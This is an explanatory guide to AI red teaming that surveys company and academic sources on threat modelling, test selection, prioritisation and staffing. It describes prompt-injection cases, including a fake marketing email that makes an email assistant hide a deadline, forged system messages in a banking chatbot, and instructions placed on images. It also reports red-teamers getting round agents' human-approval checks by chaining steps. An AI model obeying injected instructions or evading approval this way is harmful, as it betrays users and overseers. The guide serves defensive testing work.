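# Running an AI red team: choosing what to test, finding the right people and avoiding common mistakes

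## What an AI red team does and what its published lessons rest on

An AI red team is a group of people, or software they direct, who try to make an AI system fail so that someone can fix the failure before it does harm. Some act as attackers. Others use the system as a careless or distressed person might, because much harm involves no attacker. The people who build, defend and repair the system are the blue team. Microsoft and Google have their own red teams. OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*.

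### The terms, shown on an email assistant

In an assistant that summarises email, the *model* is the trained network that reads the messages and writes the summary. The *system* is the whole product around that network: the connection to the mailbox, the tools that can archive a message or mark it as read, the filters, and the window that shows the summary. A team that tests only the model, through a chat window, won't see how the system handles an email from a stranger.

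A *threat model* states who might cause harm, what they can do, what they want and what would result. Here the threat might be a stranger who can email the user but cannot log in, and who wants the user to miss a deadline so that a contract lapses. The stranger would use *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that included almost exactly this case. Participants wrote their instructions into a fake marketing email. In a successful attack, the assistant marked the message about the deadline as read and gave the user a normal-looking summary that left it out.

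In a *jailbreak*, the user words a request so that the model produces something its safety training should make it refuse, such as a threatening letter to a former partner. The same assistant can also cause harm when nobody intends any, for example by garbling the dose in a message from a clinic. To recognise that error, the team may need a *subject-matter expert*, someone with professional knowledge of the harm, here a physician or pharmacist.

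Before testing begins, the team agrees on *rules of engagement*, the written limits on what it may target, access and do. For the email assistant, these would restrict the team to invented accounts and keep it out of real mailboxes. After testing, the team calculates the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that count as successful under a stated rule. When there are too many answers for people to read, the team uses a *judge model*, a language model set to grade another model's output, to identify the failures. The blue team then makes repairs and the red team attacks again. Repeated rounds of attack, repair and retest are called a *break-fix cycle*.

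### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red team" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game the Prussian army used in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems.

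Military red teaming also involved questioning one's own side's assumptions, and the US Army set up a programme at Fort Leavenworth to teach officers to do this after the intelligence failures of the early 2000s. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has mostly lost this practice, because teams look for flaws in a finished model and seldom ask at the outset whether the problem needs AI. People also disagree about whether a red team has to imitate an adversary. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods. According to a note in the workshop summary, some red-teamers and researchers disagree, because the term now also covers safety testing in which nobody imitates an adversary. Company practice fits this wider usage. For example, OpenAI's list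 of areas to test includes overconfident medical answers, which can occur without an adversary.

One difference when testing an AI system is that its outputs vary from run to run, whereas a classic software exploit, once found, usually works every time. In *How Google Does It*, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) compare attacks on AI to social engineering, or talking a person into something, because the same approach may succeed in the morning and fail in the afternoon. One successful attack therefore proves that the system can fail, but one harmless answer is only weak evidence that it will resist the attack, so a team has to repeat an attack to learn how often it works.

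The other change is that people must often judge whether anything went wrong. Whether an intruder got into a server is a matter of fact, but an answer about explosives may be a disaster, a chemistry lesson or a passage from a thriller. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, separate "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, on whose definition and seriousness people disagree, from "consentive" ones, such as leaked private data, which they regard as unacceptable in any setting. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. The line is less firm than they draw it, since they count help with phishing emails as consentive, yet a company that runs phishing drills for its own staff wants that help. For either kind of risk, somebody on the red team or outside it has to decide what counts as a failure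 in this product, for these users, and sensible people may disagree.

### Why a benchmark does not do the same job

A *safety benchmark* is a fixed set of test items, scored the same way for every model. For example, five models can be compared by how many of the same 500 requests for dangerous advice they refuse. Red team results are much harder to compare, because members follow whatever looks promising, and two teams working on one product will probably find different problems. But a red team may find harms that nobody had written a test item for. One of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account by Microsoft's AI red team of its own work, is that red teams look for new harms and harms specific to one use, while benchmarks measure harms that someone has already defined.

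Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers caught the speech version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, imitating the user's own voice in its answers without being asked to. This was a new harm, and probably no one would have thought to write a test for it beforehand. OpenAI then turned the discovery into a fixed test that detects departures from the preset voices. It did something similar for the image generator DALL-E 3, using a language model to expand red-teamers' prompts into a larger test set.

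Such tests also become outdated. Dziemian and colleagues turned their contest into a benchmark of 2,679 attacks, but they plan to hold new rounds with new scenarios because, they say, attackers who adapt have easily got past defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

In practice people blur red teaming and benchmarking. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who make or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty of them understood red teaming as a search through an endless space of possible inputs, in which coverage and variety matter. The other two treated it as a labelling problem, with harm defined in advance and accuracy measured against the labels, which is hard to distinguish from benchmarking. Ten of the 22 worked with datasets that other people had made. A product team that downloads such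 a dataset, runs it once against its email assistant and reports the percentage has run a benchmark. This takes little effort and may well be worth doing, but it will not uncover the missing deadline.

### What the advice rests on

Most advice on how to run a red team comes from companies that describe their own work. Microsoft's paper draws its lessons, a handful of case studies and a scheme for describing attacks from more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Such an account is good evidence that a given failure occurred in a real product. It is also one of the few sources on how the work is done inside a large company, since outsiders rarely get access. The lessons may all be right, but the paper cannot establish that, and it is weak evidence that the team's methods are better than others. The team reports on itself, selects its own cases and had no comparison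 group of similar products that went untested or that someone else tested in another way.

The same goes for the accounts from Google and OpenAI. Fabian, who directs red teaming at Google, and Rosenblatt write that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a product gives the model data and the ability to act. The claim is plausible and agrees with Microsoft's emphasis on attacking whole systems, but they give no count to support it. Agreement between companies is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because they read each other's work. OpenAI's paper cites earlier descriptions of red teaming by Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

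Interviews can bring out what such accounts omit, including why people chose one approach, what they assumed without noticing and where they felt stuck. Nineteen of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed studied only single prompts, although several thought longer conversations mattered too. In *Organization Matters* (2025), another interview study, some practitioners saw themselves as stand-ins for hackers and others as something closer to content moderators.

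The main weakness of the interview evidence is that it depends on who agrees to talk. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looked for people through public datasets and papers. They sent 76 invitations, 16 of them to people in industry, and three of those 16 accepted. Fifteen of their interviewees were PhD students and one was still at high school. Their findings are much more informative about people who publish attack datasets than about a team that tests an unreleased product under a confidentiality agreement. Even candid interviews cannot show whether a practice finds more failures than its alternatives.

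Public competitions measure how often attacks succeed. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Newer models have since replaced both.) The organisers hid the models' names so that reputation would not influence the attacks. The percentages still need careful reading, because they depend on what is counted. Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is about 3% of attempts or 13% of submissions. They also spread their effort unevenly, and a few skilled people had an outsized influence on the results.

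Prizes can also give participants a reason to stay where success comes easily. An earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), divided $171,800 partly according to the number and speed of successful attacks.

Participants in the Dziemian contest also knew more than a real attacker usually would. They could read the conversation so far, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen in the world. But a criminal with more at stake than a share of a $40,000 prize pool might be more skilled or patient than the participants, and so do better despite knowing less. A competition does firmly establish that a weakness exists and that people without inside access to the model can find it. *Reality Check*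 (2025) proposes pairing red teaming with field tests to learn whether a weakness turns up in ordinary use.

Finding out whether a choice in the design of an exercise changes its results requires varying that choice and holding everything else constant, which few people have done. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) did this for the wording of the instructions. Such an experiment can isolate a cause, which none of the other evidence can. However, software played the attackers, a single judge model scored the answers, and part of the evidence is observational because some features of the instructions were bundled together. The experiment also does not show whether the cause works the same way on people, and Feffer, Qian and colleagues say that simulations do not replace studies with human participants.

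### The charge of security theatre, and the reply

The news that a company has red-teamed its model should give very little comfort, according to a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues. They examined 104 research papers and the public records of six exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it, what it should cover or what should follow. Some crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the projects lasted six or seven months. Only three of the six exercises led to the publication of specific examples of harmful output. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and outsiders often could not tell whether the fixes were adequate. Feffer and colleagues argue that offering such a loosely defined activity as the answer to every safety concern verges on "security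 theater".

Their remedy is a list of questions for a team to answer and write down:

- Before the exercise: which version of the model or system is under test, and with which safeguards? What is the threat model? How much risk is acceptable, and what would count as success? Could somebody else reproduce the exercise? Who is on the team, and what are they likely to miss?
- During it: do the testers' time, computing power and access resemble those of a real adversary? What instructions do they have, and what tools?
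- Afterwards: who gets to see the report, and what did the work cost? Who is responsible for each repair, and how will anyone know that it worked?

Feffer and colleagues offer the list as a starting point and leave its evaluation to later research, so although it looks sensible, it is not a validated procedure. They concede that they could see only what companies had published, and that firms may do better work that they keep private. They also acknowledge that in all six cases red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

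Practitioners have mostly accepted the more modest half of this critique. Microsoft's team cites it, grants that some scepticism about the field is healthy, and offers its own experience in response. Ahmad and colleagues also cite it, and thank Michael Feffer among others for comments. They accept that red teaming is not a complete solution, because it is expensive and its results go out of date as the product changes. But they defend it as a way to discover new risks, stress-test safeguards, bring in expertise the company lacks and obtain an independent assessment.

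Critics don't seriously dispute the first three. The fourth is harder to accept, because OpenAI's own staff generally make the first decisions about what to test, and the company also decides who does the testing and what access they get. Outsiders working on those terms can find things a developer didn't expect, but they are less able to vouch for the developer.

The dispute comes down to the difference between finding failures and certifying that there are none. The case for using red teaming to find failures is good, and even the critics' own six examples support it. Certification is difficult partly because, as CSET's summary puts it, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. That limit is logical, so better definitions would not remove it, though they would let an outsider see how hard the team had looked. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*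 (2025), which argues for more public red teaming, still describes the field as lacking a coherent theoretical foundation. Ahmad and colleagues themselves want red teaming combined with thresholds that somebody outside the company sets, and with some way of holding developers to account for the risks it uncovers.

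## Choosing what to test

Even a simple email assistant accepts more possible inputs than a red team could try in a lifetime, so what the team finds depends mostly on what it chooses to test. A team that spends two weeks getting the assistant to write rude poems will learn little about its other problems.

### Working backwards from the harm

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends that a team first name an effect that would matter outside the system, then ask how somebody could bring it about. With the hidden deadline, the team would start from the lapsed contract and work back to a stranger who wants it to lapse. The stranger's only way in is an email, and the weakness is that the assistant follows instructions in text it was only supposed to summarise. The team can then send such an email to an invented account and check whether the warning about the deadline still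 appears in the summary. Security engineers call this kind of reasoning threat modelling.

Microsoft's team argues that starting from effects makes the findings more likely to concern real risks. This approach also settles in advance what counts as a failure. CSET's guide to choosing red-teaming tools gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it may give the testers lockpicks and rope. If it fears a con artist who talks an employee into opening the vault, it may give them personnel files instead, since lockpicks would only arouse suspicion. If the bank equips its testers for the wrong threat, they may fail to open the vault, and the bank may feel safer than it should.

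The easiest mistake when choosing what to test is to start from a favourite technique. The team runs an attack because somebody is good at it or a tool automates it, and only afterwards looks for a harm that the result could relate to. CSET examined 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, and argues in its guide that every tool has a threat model built in. For example, a tool that tries to make an office assistant email confidential files to an attacker does not fully measure the risk that the same assistant destroys the company's servers while working for an honest employee. The tool will still produce a percentage, which the team could mistake for a measure of that second risk.

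To find the harms, a team can begin with what needs protecting. Microsoft's threat modelling guide, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, includes users' safety and their trust in the output as well as obvious items such as private data. It warns that teams often under-protect abstract things like trust and correctness. It also tells teams to ask what the system should never do. For the email assistant, one answer might be that it should never send a message outside the company without the user's approval, a rule definite enough to test easily.

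Red-teamers shouldn't draw up this list alone. In its 2025 guide to red teaming, Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, divides the work among several groups. Attack specialists explain what worries them and how an attack might work. Data scientists and security staff then judge whether it is feasible in the actual system and how far the damage would spread. Product and risk managers estimate the consequences for the business. Nobody writes a detailed attack plan until these steps are done. The guide also recommends asking experts in the field, such as pharmacists and lawyers for a healthcare product, because they know which answers would break the law.

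This procedure is biased towards harms to the company. In Japan AISI's worked example, the consequences include lost sales, a falling share price and lawsuits from shareholders. The guide also tells managers to consider safety, but nobody in the meeting represents people who never bought the product, so someone has to deliberately ask about them.

### Microsoft's scheme, applied to the email assistant

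Microsoft's red team describes every attack or failure with the same five parts. The *system* is the model or product under test. The *actor* is the person the red-teamers imitate, who may be hostile or innocent. *Tactics, techniques and procedures* describe what the actor does. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as gathering information, a technique is a method, such as a jailbreak, and a procedure is the exact series of steps that somebody else could repeat. The *weakness* is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the *impact* is the damage that follows. Where it can, the team takes the names of tactics and techniques from two public catalogues kept by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, one covering attacks on computer systems in general and the other attacks on AI.

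*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* applies the scheme to a scammer's attack on an email assistant. The table below shows that example, along with the hidden deadline and the garbled dose from the previous section.

| Part | A scammer's link | A hidden deadline | A garbled dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant that summarises email | The same assistant, with permission to mark messages as read | The same assistant |
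| Actor | Scammer | Stranger who wants a contract to lapse | Patient who reads a summary |
| Tactics and techniques | Prompt injection that makes the summary include a malicious link | Prompt injection in a fake marketing email | None: ordinary use |
| Weakness | The model does not reliably separate instructions from the text it reads | The same, and the assistant can change messages without asking | The model can miscopy figures, and the summary does not show the original |
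| Impact | The user clicks and loses data or installs malware | The user misses the deadline | The patient takes the wrong amount |

Separating weakness from impact helps when someone proposes a repair. A filter that removes suspicious links would stop the scammer but not the stranger, whose email contains no link. Requiring the user's approval before the assistant marks anything as read would help against the stranger even if the model followed the instructions, but the summary could still omit the warning. The scheme allows for this because one attack may exploit several weaknesses and one weakness may need several repairs.

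The same weakness has had a different impact in a real product, the Comet browser. Its maker, the AI search company Perplexity, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test it before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that the testers worked from a threat model and demonstrated four prompt injection techniques that could extract a user's private information from Gmail through the browser's assistant.

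The scheme works less well for users who mean no harm. In one operation, Microsoft's red-teamers played people in distress, and the write-up lists their method under "Defense Evasion", a tactic from the attack catalogue. That label describes the testers' role-play, but a grieving person who talks to a chatbot isn't evading anything, so a team that borrows the scheme would do better to leave that line blank. Microsoft's team invites others to use parts of the scheme, because it thinks individual frameworks are often too restrictive.

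### What the system can do and where people use it

By now the team probably has far more candidate tests than it can run. Microsoft's team cuts the list down by considering what the system can do and where people will use it.

A model can only follow an instruction it can understand. Base64 is a standard way of rewriting data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models can often read it, so they may follow a harmful instruction written that way, but a small model may not be able to read it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* calls such a model "capability constrained" and says that testing it with advanced encodings is likely a waste of resources. Suppose a team has planned three days of these attacks on the small model in a cheap email assistant. The team could first ask the model, several times, to decode a harmless sentence. If the answers are nonsense,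 it can spend the three days on something else. The check also helps the team avoid reporting a harmless answer as evidence of good safety training when the model just didn't understand the attack.

The team has to repeat this check whenever the product changes. A newer model may read the encoding easily, and an old one may manage it once it has a tool for running code. Greater ability can also create weaknesses. When Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak.

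What can go wrong also depends on the rest of the system. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy on its work for clients, describes an organisation whose leaders had told their security staff to prepare defences against theft of their model and poisoning of its training data. But the organisation had no model to steal and no training data to poison, because its application sent requests to another company's model over the internet. In another case, Mandiant found that developers had stored a chatbot's conversations in the browser history, where someone with access to the user's computer could steal or alter them without breaking into any server.

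What people use the system for matters just as much. Microsoft's team gives the example of a model used both for creative writing and for summarising patient records, and judges the second use much riskier. The two uses also call for different tests. A writing assistant is supposed to make things up, and its stories can include violence. Its testers might check whether asking for a story can get it to give working instructions for building a weapon, or whether it will write sexual scenes about a real person. With patient records, making things up is the main danger. Testers would look for summaries that drop an allergy, change a dose or mix up two patients with the same surname. They would also check that the model doesn't refuse to summarise a stabbing or an overdose, since a refusal that might only annoy a novelist could leave a doctor without information they need.

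Companies that tested their own products with outside help seem to have reached a similar view. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports on a pilot in Singapore that paired organisations using AI applications with specialist testing firms. Participants mostly wrote test data for their own applications, and rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to check content safety in products open to the public. Most were interested in risks to accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules of their field, and content safety. They had volunteered for the pilot, so they may have been more careful than most companies.

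A team that copies a generic list of harms skips this work. It may spend days testing a tax calculator for hate speech and never ask whether the calculator gets the tax wrong. Published lists are still useful for jogging the memory. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which catalogues ways in which AI agents fail, describes itself as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It advises builders to take each category and ask whether it can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether anything would detect or prevent it. Yet it also tells red-teamers to treat its seven new categories as mandatory. That sits awkwardly with the first piece of advice, since one of the categories concerns agents that operate a screen and another concerns agents that delegate to each other, and many products do neither. The sensible reading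 is that a team must consider every category and may strike one out if it writes down why. (Keyword lists set by a regulator are different, because the company has to test those whatever the team thinks of them.)

### Why testing the model alone misses failures

Microsoft's red team tested a product that used AI to process video and found a serious flaw in its outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a specially made file to make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf, which might have given the attacker access to internal resources. The product's owners updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. The flaw had nothing to do with the model, so prompting the model would not have revealed it.

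*5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a banking chatbot that Mandiant attacked before its release. Ordinary web flaws gave the testers their way in, though the model also played a part. The testers quickly found an exposed connection point that let them inject commands into the database and take control of its server. They also found that the application sent the chat history back to the server in a form that was easy to intercept and edit, so they inserted fake messages marked as coming from the system, a label that normally carries the developer's instructions. The model relied heavily on earlier dialogue and accepted the fake messages, which allowed the testers to make unauthorised changes to accounts.

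A tester at the chat window can write only as a customer. The chatbot might have refused every improper request made that way and earned an excellent score. Much of the repair is ordinary engineering. Daniels and Muneer recommend cryptographically signing the conversation history so that the server can detect changes, and discarding system messages sent from the user's side.

Some failures appear only when two parts that seem sound on their own interact. Mandiant's testers typed malicious code into a customer's chatbot, and the chatbot cleaned it up properly before displaying it. But when the testers asked for a summary of the application's log, the system loaded the original code into a browser program, which gave them access to other parts of the customer's cloud service. Microsoft's threat-modelling guide likewise reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps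 between components than at their obvious boundaries.

Neither company says how common such failures are, and Mandiant sells the kind of testing that its stories recommend. The research literature doesn't settle the question either, because it covers AI and conventional security testing separately. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional cybersecurity red teams. None of the AI papers reported scanning for ordinary software flaws, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers may differ from what company teams do, as Microsoft's and Mandiant's cases show. Sinha and colleagues want the two kinds of team to merge, because an attacker takes the easiest way in, whichever specialist is responsible for it. They acknowledge an opposing view, that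 AI is different enough that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

Testing the model by itself is still useful. The practitioner's essay *Red-teaming* distinguishes testing whether the safeguards work from testing what the model could do if they failed. A product's filter may block every question about nerve agents and so hide the fact that the underlying model can answer them. A company that supplies a model to thousands of other firms needs to know that, and it can't test all their products. A team responsible for one product should usually begin with the product.

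### Simple attacks first

After choosing a harm and a system, the team has to choose how to attack. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based methods, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods, which are common in academic work, use a model's inner workings to calculate how to change an input, bit by bit, until the model gives the desired output. They are powerful, and specialists are tempted to use them to show off their skill, but they need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give.

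One of its examples is a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers asked in text, but often complied when they put the instructions on an image. The paper also cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that an AI phishing detector had missed, possibly because their creators designed them to evade it. The creators' tricks included cropping, masking or stretching a logo.

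In many of the most damaging attacks that Microsoft's red team carried out on AI agents over twelve months, the testers first needed details of how the system was built. According to the company's 2026 taxonomy, they could often get these by asking the system directly. Mandiant likewise got an agent to list its tools by asking.

An elaborate attack can also be pointless because the attacker has an easier way to the same end. Sinha and colleagues repeat the common criticism that jailbreak research seldom checks whether a web search would turn up the same forbidden information. They also object to research that pursues small gains in attack success rate and ignores the attack's consequences. Before a team spends a week on a jailbreak, it should check whether someone could get the same information from a web search.

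The advice to start simple depends on how much effort attacks take. Microsoft's team wrote in January 2025 that real attackers seldom bother with elaborate methods because most models are easy to jailbreak. Attackers would have more reason to use such methods if defences stopped the easy attacks, or if expertise became easier to get, for example through AI. Mandiant's report describes attackers who by the end of 2025 were using AI agents that needed little human supervision. Attackers also have full access to any model whose trained weights are public, so gradient methods are a realistic threat to those models. A team that protects such a model, or that expects attacks from government hackers, has reason to test the elaborate attacks as well. It should still try the simple ones first so that it doesn't miss an obvious weakness.

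### Users who mean no harm

Threat modelling comes from security, where the focus is on attackers, so a team can easily leave out harmless users. Microsoft's team points out that a system may produce the same harmful content for a user who worked hard to extract it and for one who asked an innocent question, and considers the second case probably worse. Unlike an attacker, the innocent user didn't seek or expect the content, and anyone who asks a similar question may get it too.

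To find these failures, testers have to act like ordinary users, which can be hard for people whose job is to attack systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes an operation in which red-teamers checked an image generator for gender bias. They wrote everyday prompts that didn't mention anyone's gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room. Because a single image can't show whether a generator is biased, they ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. In other operations, they held long conversations while posing as someone who had lost a loved one, someone who wanted mental health advice and someone who spoke of self-harm.

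Microsoft's threat-modelling guide lists three ways ordinary users get into trouble. They may overestimate the system and treat its guesses as expert judgement, use its answers for something it was never designed for, or accept mistakes because the design makes them hard to spot. CSET gives the example of a general chatbot that knows some law. Its users may have no legal training and not realise that it can be wrong. If they rely on invented information in court, a judge may fine them. CSET's proposed defence is for the chatbot to decline to give legal advice and point to reputable sources. A red team would therefore test whether it does this when a worried tenant asks a reasonable question.

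Japan AISI suggests inventing typical users and working out what each would type. For the email assistant, one might be a retired man who reads only the summaries because the full messages are in small print. The garbled dose is far more dangerous to him than to a user who opens every email, and a team that thought only about scammers would probably miss him. But invented users reflect the assumptions of whoever invents them. Records of real use help correct for this, if the company has them and may lawfully look at them.

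### Depth or breadth

Even a well-chosen list is usually too long for the time available, so a team can study one scenario thoroughly or many lightly. *Red-teaming* gives an example from cybersecurity. A team could spend all its time testing whether a model will help build an open redirect, a link that appears to lead to a trusted site but forwards the visitor elsewhere. It would understand that danger very well but not know whether the model will help build a phishing site. If it instead tested redirects, phishing, malware and more, it would understand none of them properly.

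Suppose a team has time for 200 attempts, and every scenario it might test contains a flaw that appears in 5% of attempts. With one attempt at each of 200 scenarios, the team can expect to find about ten flaws. With ten attempts at each of 20 scenarios it would find about eight, and with 50 attempts at each of four scenarios, just under four. Testing more scenarios therefore finds more flaws, but a pass after one attempt is almost no evidence that a scenario is free of them, since about 190 of the 200 flawed scenarios would pass. A pass after 50 attempts is stronger evidence, because that many attempts would miss the flaw only about 8% of the time.

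The arithmetic treats all flaws as equally serious and all attempts as independent. In practice, testers learn as they go, so their fiftieth attempt is usually better than their first, which favours depth. Some failures also can't be found by a quick search with single prompts, however wide the search is. In its 2026 taxonomy, Microsoft reports that its red-teamers often got round the human approval that agents are supposed to seek. One method was to build up a series of steps, none of which clearly needed review, although the combined result did.

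The choice between breadth and depth depends on the decision that the results will inform. If a company wants to know where a new product is weak, it makes sense to search broadly, then look more closely wherever the team finds problems. If the company wants to know whether one very serious harm is under control, the team needs to study that harm in depth from the start, and should say plainly that it didn't test for others. How to divide the time is a matter of judgement. *Red-teaming* offers no data on this, but expresses the hope that better tools will make the choice less painful.

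### Ranking five tests: an invented example

Teams often use scores to decide what to test first. In this invented example, a team has ten working days to test the email assistant and has thought of five tests. It scores each harm from 1 to 5 for both severity and exposure, meaning how many users are likely to encounter it. It then multiplies the two scores and divides the result by the number of days the test would take.

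| Candidate test | Severity | Exposure | Cost in days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the assistant hide a deadline | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5.3 |
| A user gets the assistant to write an insulting poem | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| A summary garbles a dose in a message from a clinic | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| One customer can see another customer's mail | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.7 |
| A computer-generated string of characters makes the model write a threatening letter | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

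The ranking rightly puts the hidden deadline at the top and the elaborate attack at the bottom, but it also ranks the insulting poem twice as high as the garbled dose. If the team works down the list, the first three tests take eight days. That leaves two days for the fourth test, which needs three, so nobody checks whether customers can read each other's mail.

One problem with the scores is that the severity ratings only rank harms. A 5 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily five times as bad as a 1, yet multiplying by severity treats it that way. Exposure is largely a guess, since the tests are partly meant to measure it. Raising the mail leak's exposure from 1 to 2 would double its score to 3.3 and put it above the garbled dose. Dividing by cost also lowers the score of any harm that takes an outside expert to test, such as the garbled dose, which needs a pharmacist.

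Microsoft's threat-modelling guide argues that multiplying impact by likelihood doesn't work for products at massive scale. If the assistant writes ten million summaries a day, an error that occurs once in a million happens ten times a day. The guide therefore sets priority by impact alone and uses likelihood to choose the response. For example, rare disasters may need a person to step in, while frequent failures need an automatic control.

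Sinha and colleagues appear to disagree with Microsoft. They tell teams to weigh risk against the likelihood that somebody will exploit it, because they worry about wasting effort on far-fetched threats. Microsoft worries that people will dismiss a severe threat as unlikely. Both worries are reasonable. A list ordered only by severity will tend to fill up with extreme scenarios, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe. A team can use likelihood to remove these, dropping a test if nobody can describe a route to the harm that this system actually allows. It can then rank the remaining tests by severity, and use exposure and cost only to decide between harms that are about equally bad.

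In the example, the garbled dose and the mail leak would come first and take seven days, and the hidden deadline would take the other three. The poem and the computer-generated string would have to wait. The team might object that the poem costs only a day and would look terrible in a newspaper, and it could reasonably shorten another test to fit it in. A score can't settle that argument, but it does force people to say which number they disagree with. (Scoring the severity of failures that a team has actually found is a separate job, with evidence to go on.)

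The team should record what it leaves out. Japan AISI asks for this when a team drops a high-risk scenario for ethical, legal or social reasons, and it makes sense to do the same when the team runs out of time. Otherwise, if the final report doesn't mention a harm, readers may assume the team looked for it and found nothing.

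## Skills and people the work needs

The three tests that the email assistant's team chose require different skills. One requires someone who can probe ordinary web software to check whether one customer can see another's mail. Another requires someone who can write an email that gets the model to hide the deadline. The third requires someone like a pharmacist, who can tell a harmless change in a message about medicine from a dangerous one. Few people can do all three, so whoever staffs the team has to decide which skills to employ permanently and which to bring in when needed.

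### What each skill contributes

Threat modelling relies on thinking like an attacker. Google red-teamers Fabian and Rosenblatt call this way of thinking the most critical asset and say most security red teams already have it. They also write that many attacks on AI, including prompt injection, don't require a doctorate in computer science or mathematics, which fits their comparison of such attacks to social engineering.

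The early history of the field supports this. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, when companies had hardly any formal red teams for language models. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates and one had dropped out of community college. Several compared the work to magic or alchemy. The interviewees learned largely by copying and altering each other's published examples.

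Inie and colleagues looked for the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, so their study shows that people without formal qualifications can do this work, but not how many of them would be good at it. They also summarise other researchers' experiment with 92 participants, in which some people with no computing training jailbroke models. Participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. Models have changed a great deal since then, and Ahmad and colleagues expect jailbreaks to take more effort as models become more robust.

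Conventional security skills matter because many failures lie outside the model, as with the outdated video software and the banking chatbot in the previous section. Google has both an AI red team and a traditional one, and they regularly work together. For example, the traditional team may break into an internal system and move through the network so that the AI team can attack the systems that train or run a model. The AI team also uses intelligence about real attackers, research from Google DeepMind and the work of colleagues who test for abusive content. Most organisations can't afford all these groups, but a single experienced security engineer could have found several of the flaws that Microsoft and Mandiant describe.

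Security skills alone leave gaps too. Knowing how to break into a system is not much help in deciding whether an image generator is unfair to women. When Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed Microsoft's AI red team in 2018, he brought together cybersecurity experts, as the company did for its other products. At the same time, according to Microsoft, Forough Poursabzi was leading separate studies of AI from a responsible-use standpoint.

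Testers also need to know how models behave. Someone who does will repeat a surprising answer before reporting it, suspect that a model may comply in the twentieth message with a request it refused in the first, and be able to tell a real leak of internal instructions from an invented one. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues), a study by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, has the most thorough discussion of who has this knowledge. The researchers interviewed 26 people, mostly in 2023, and observed three public red-teaming events. One interviewee complained of "a lack of respect for expertise in testing" and said that companies recruit people off the street, or experts in other fields, and treat their results as valid.

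Other interviewees thought the opposite mistake was more serious: relying only on AI experts, who may know little about medicine or life in a small Indian town. Singh and colleagues therefore distinguish AI expertise from domain expertise, gained through training or work in a field such as law, and from cultural expertise, gained by living in a community.

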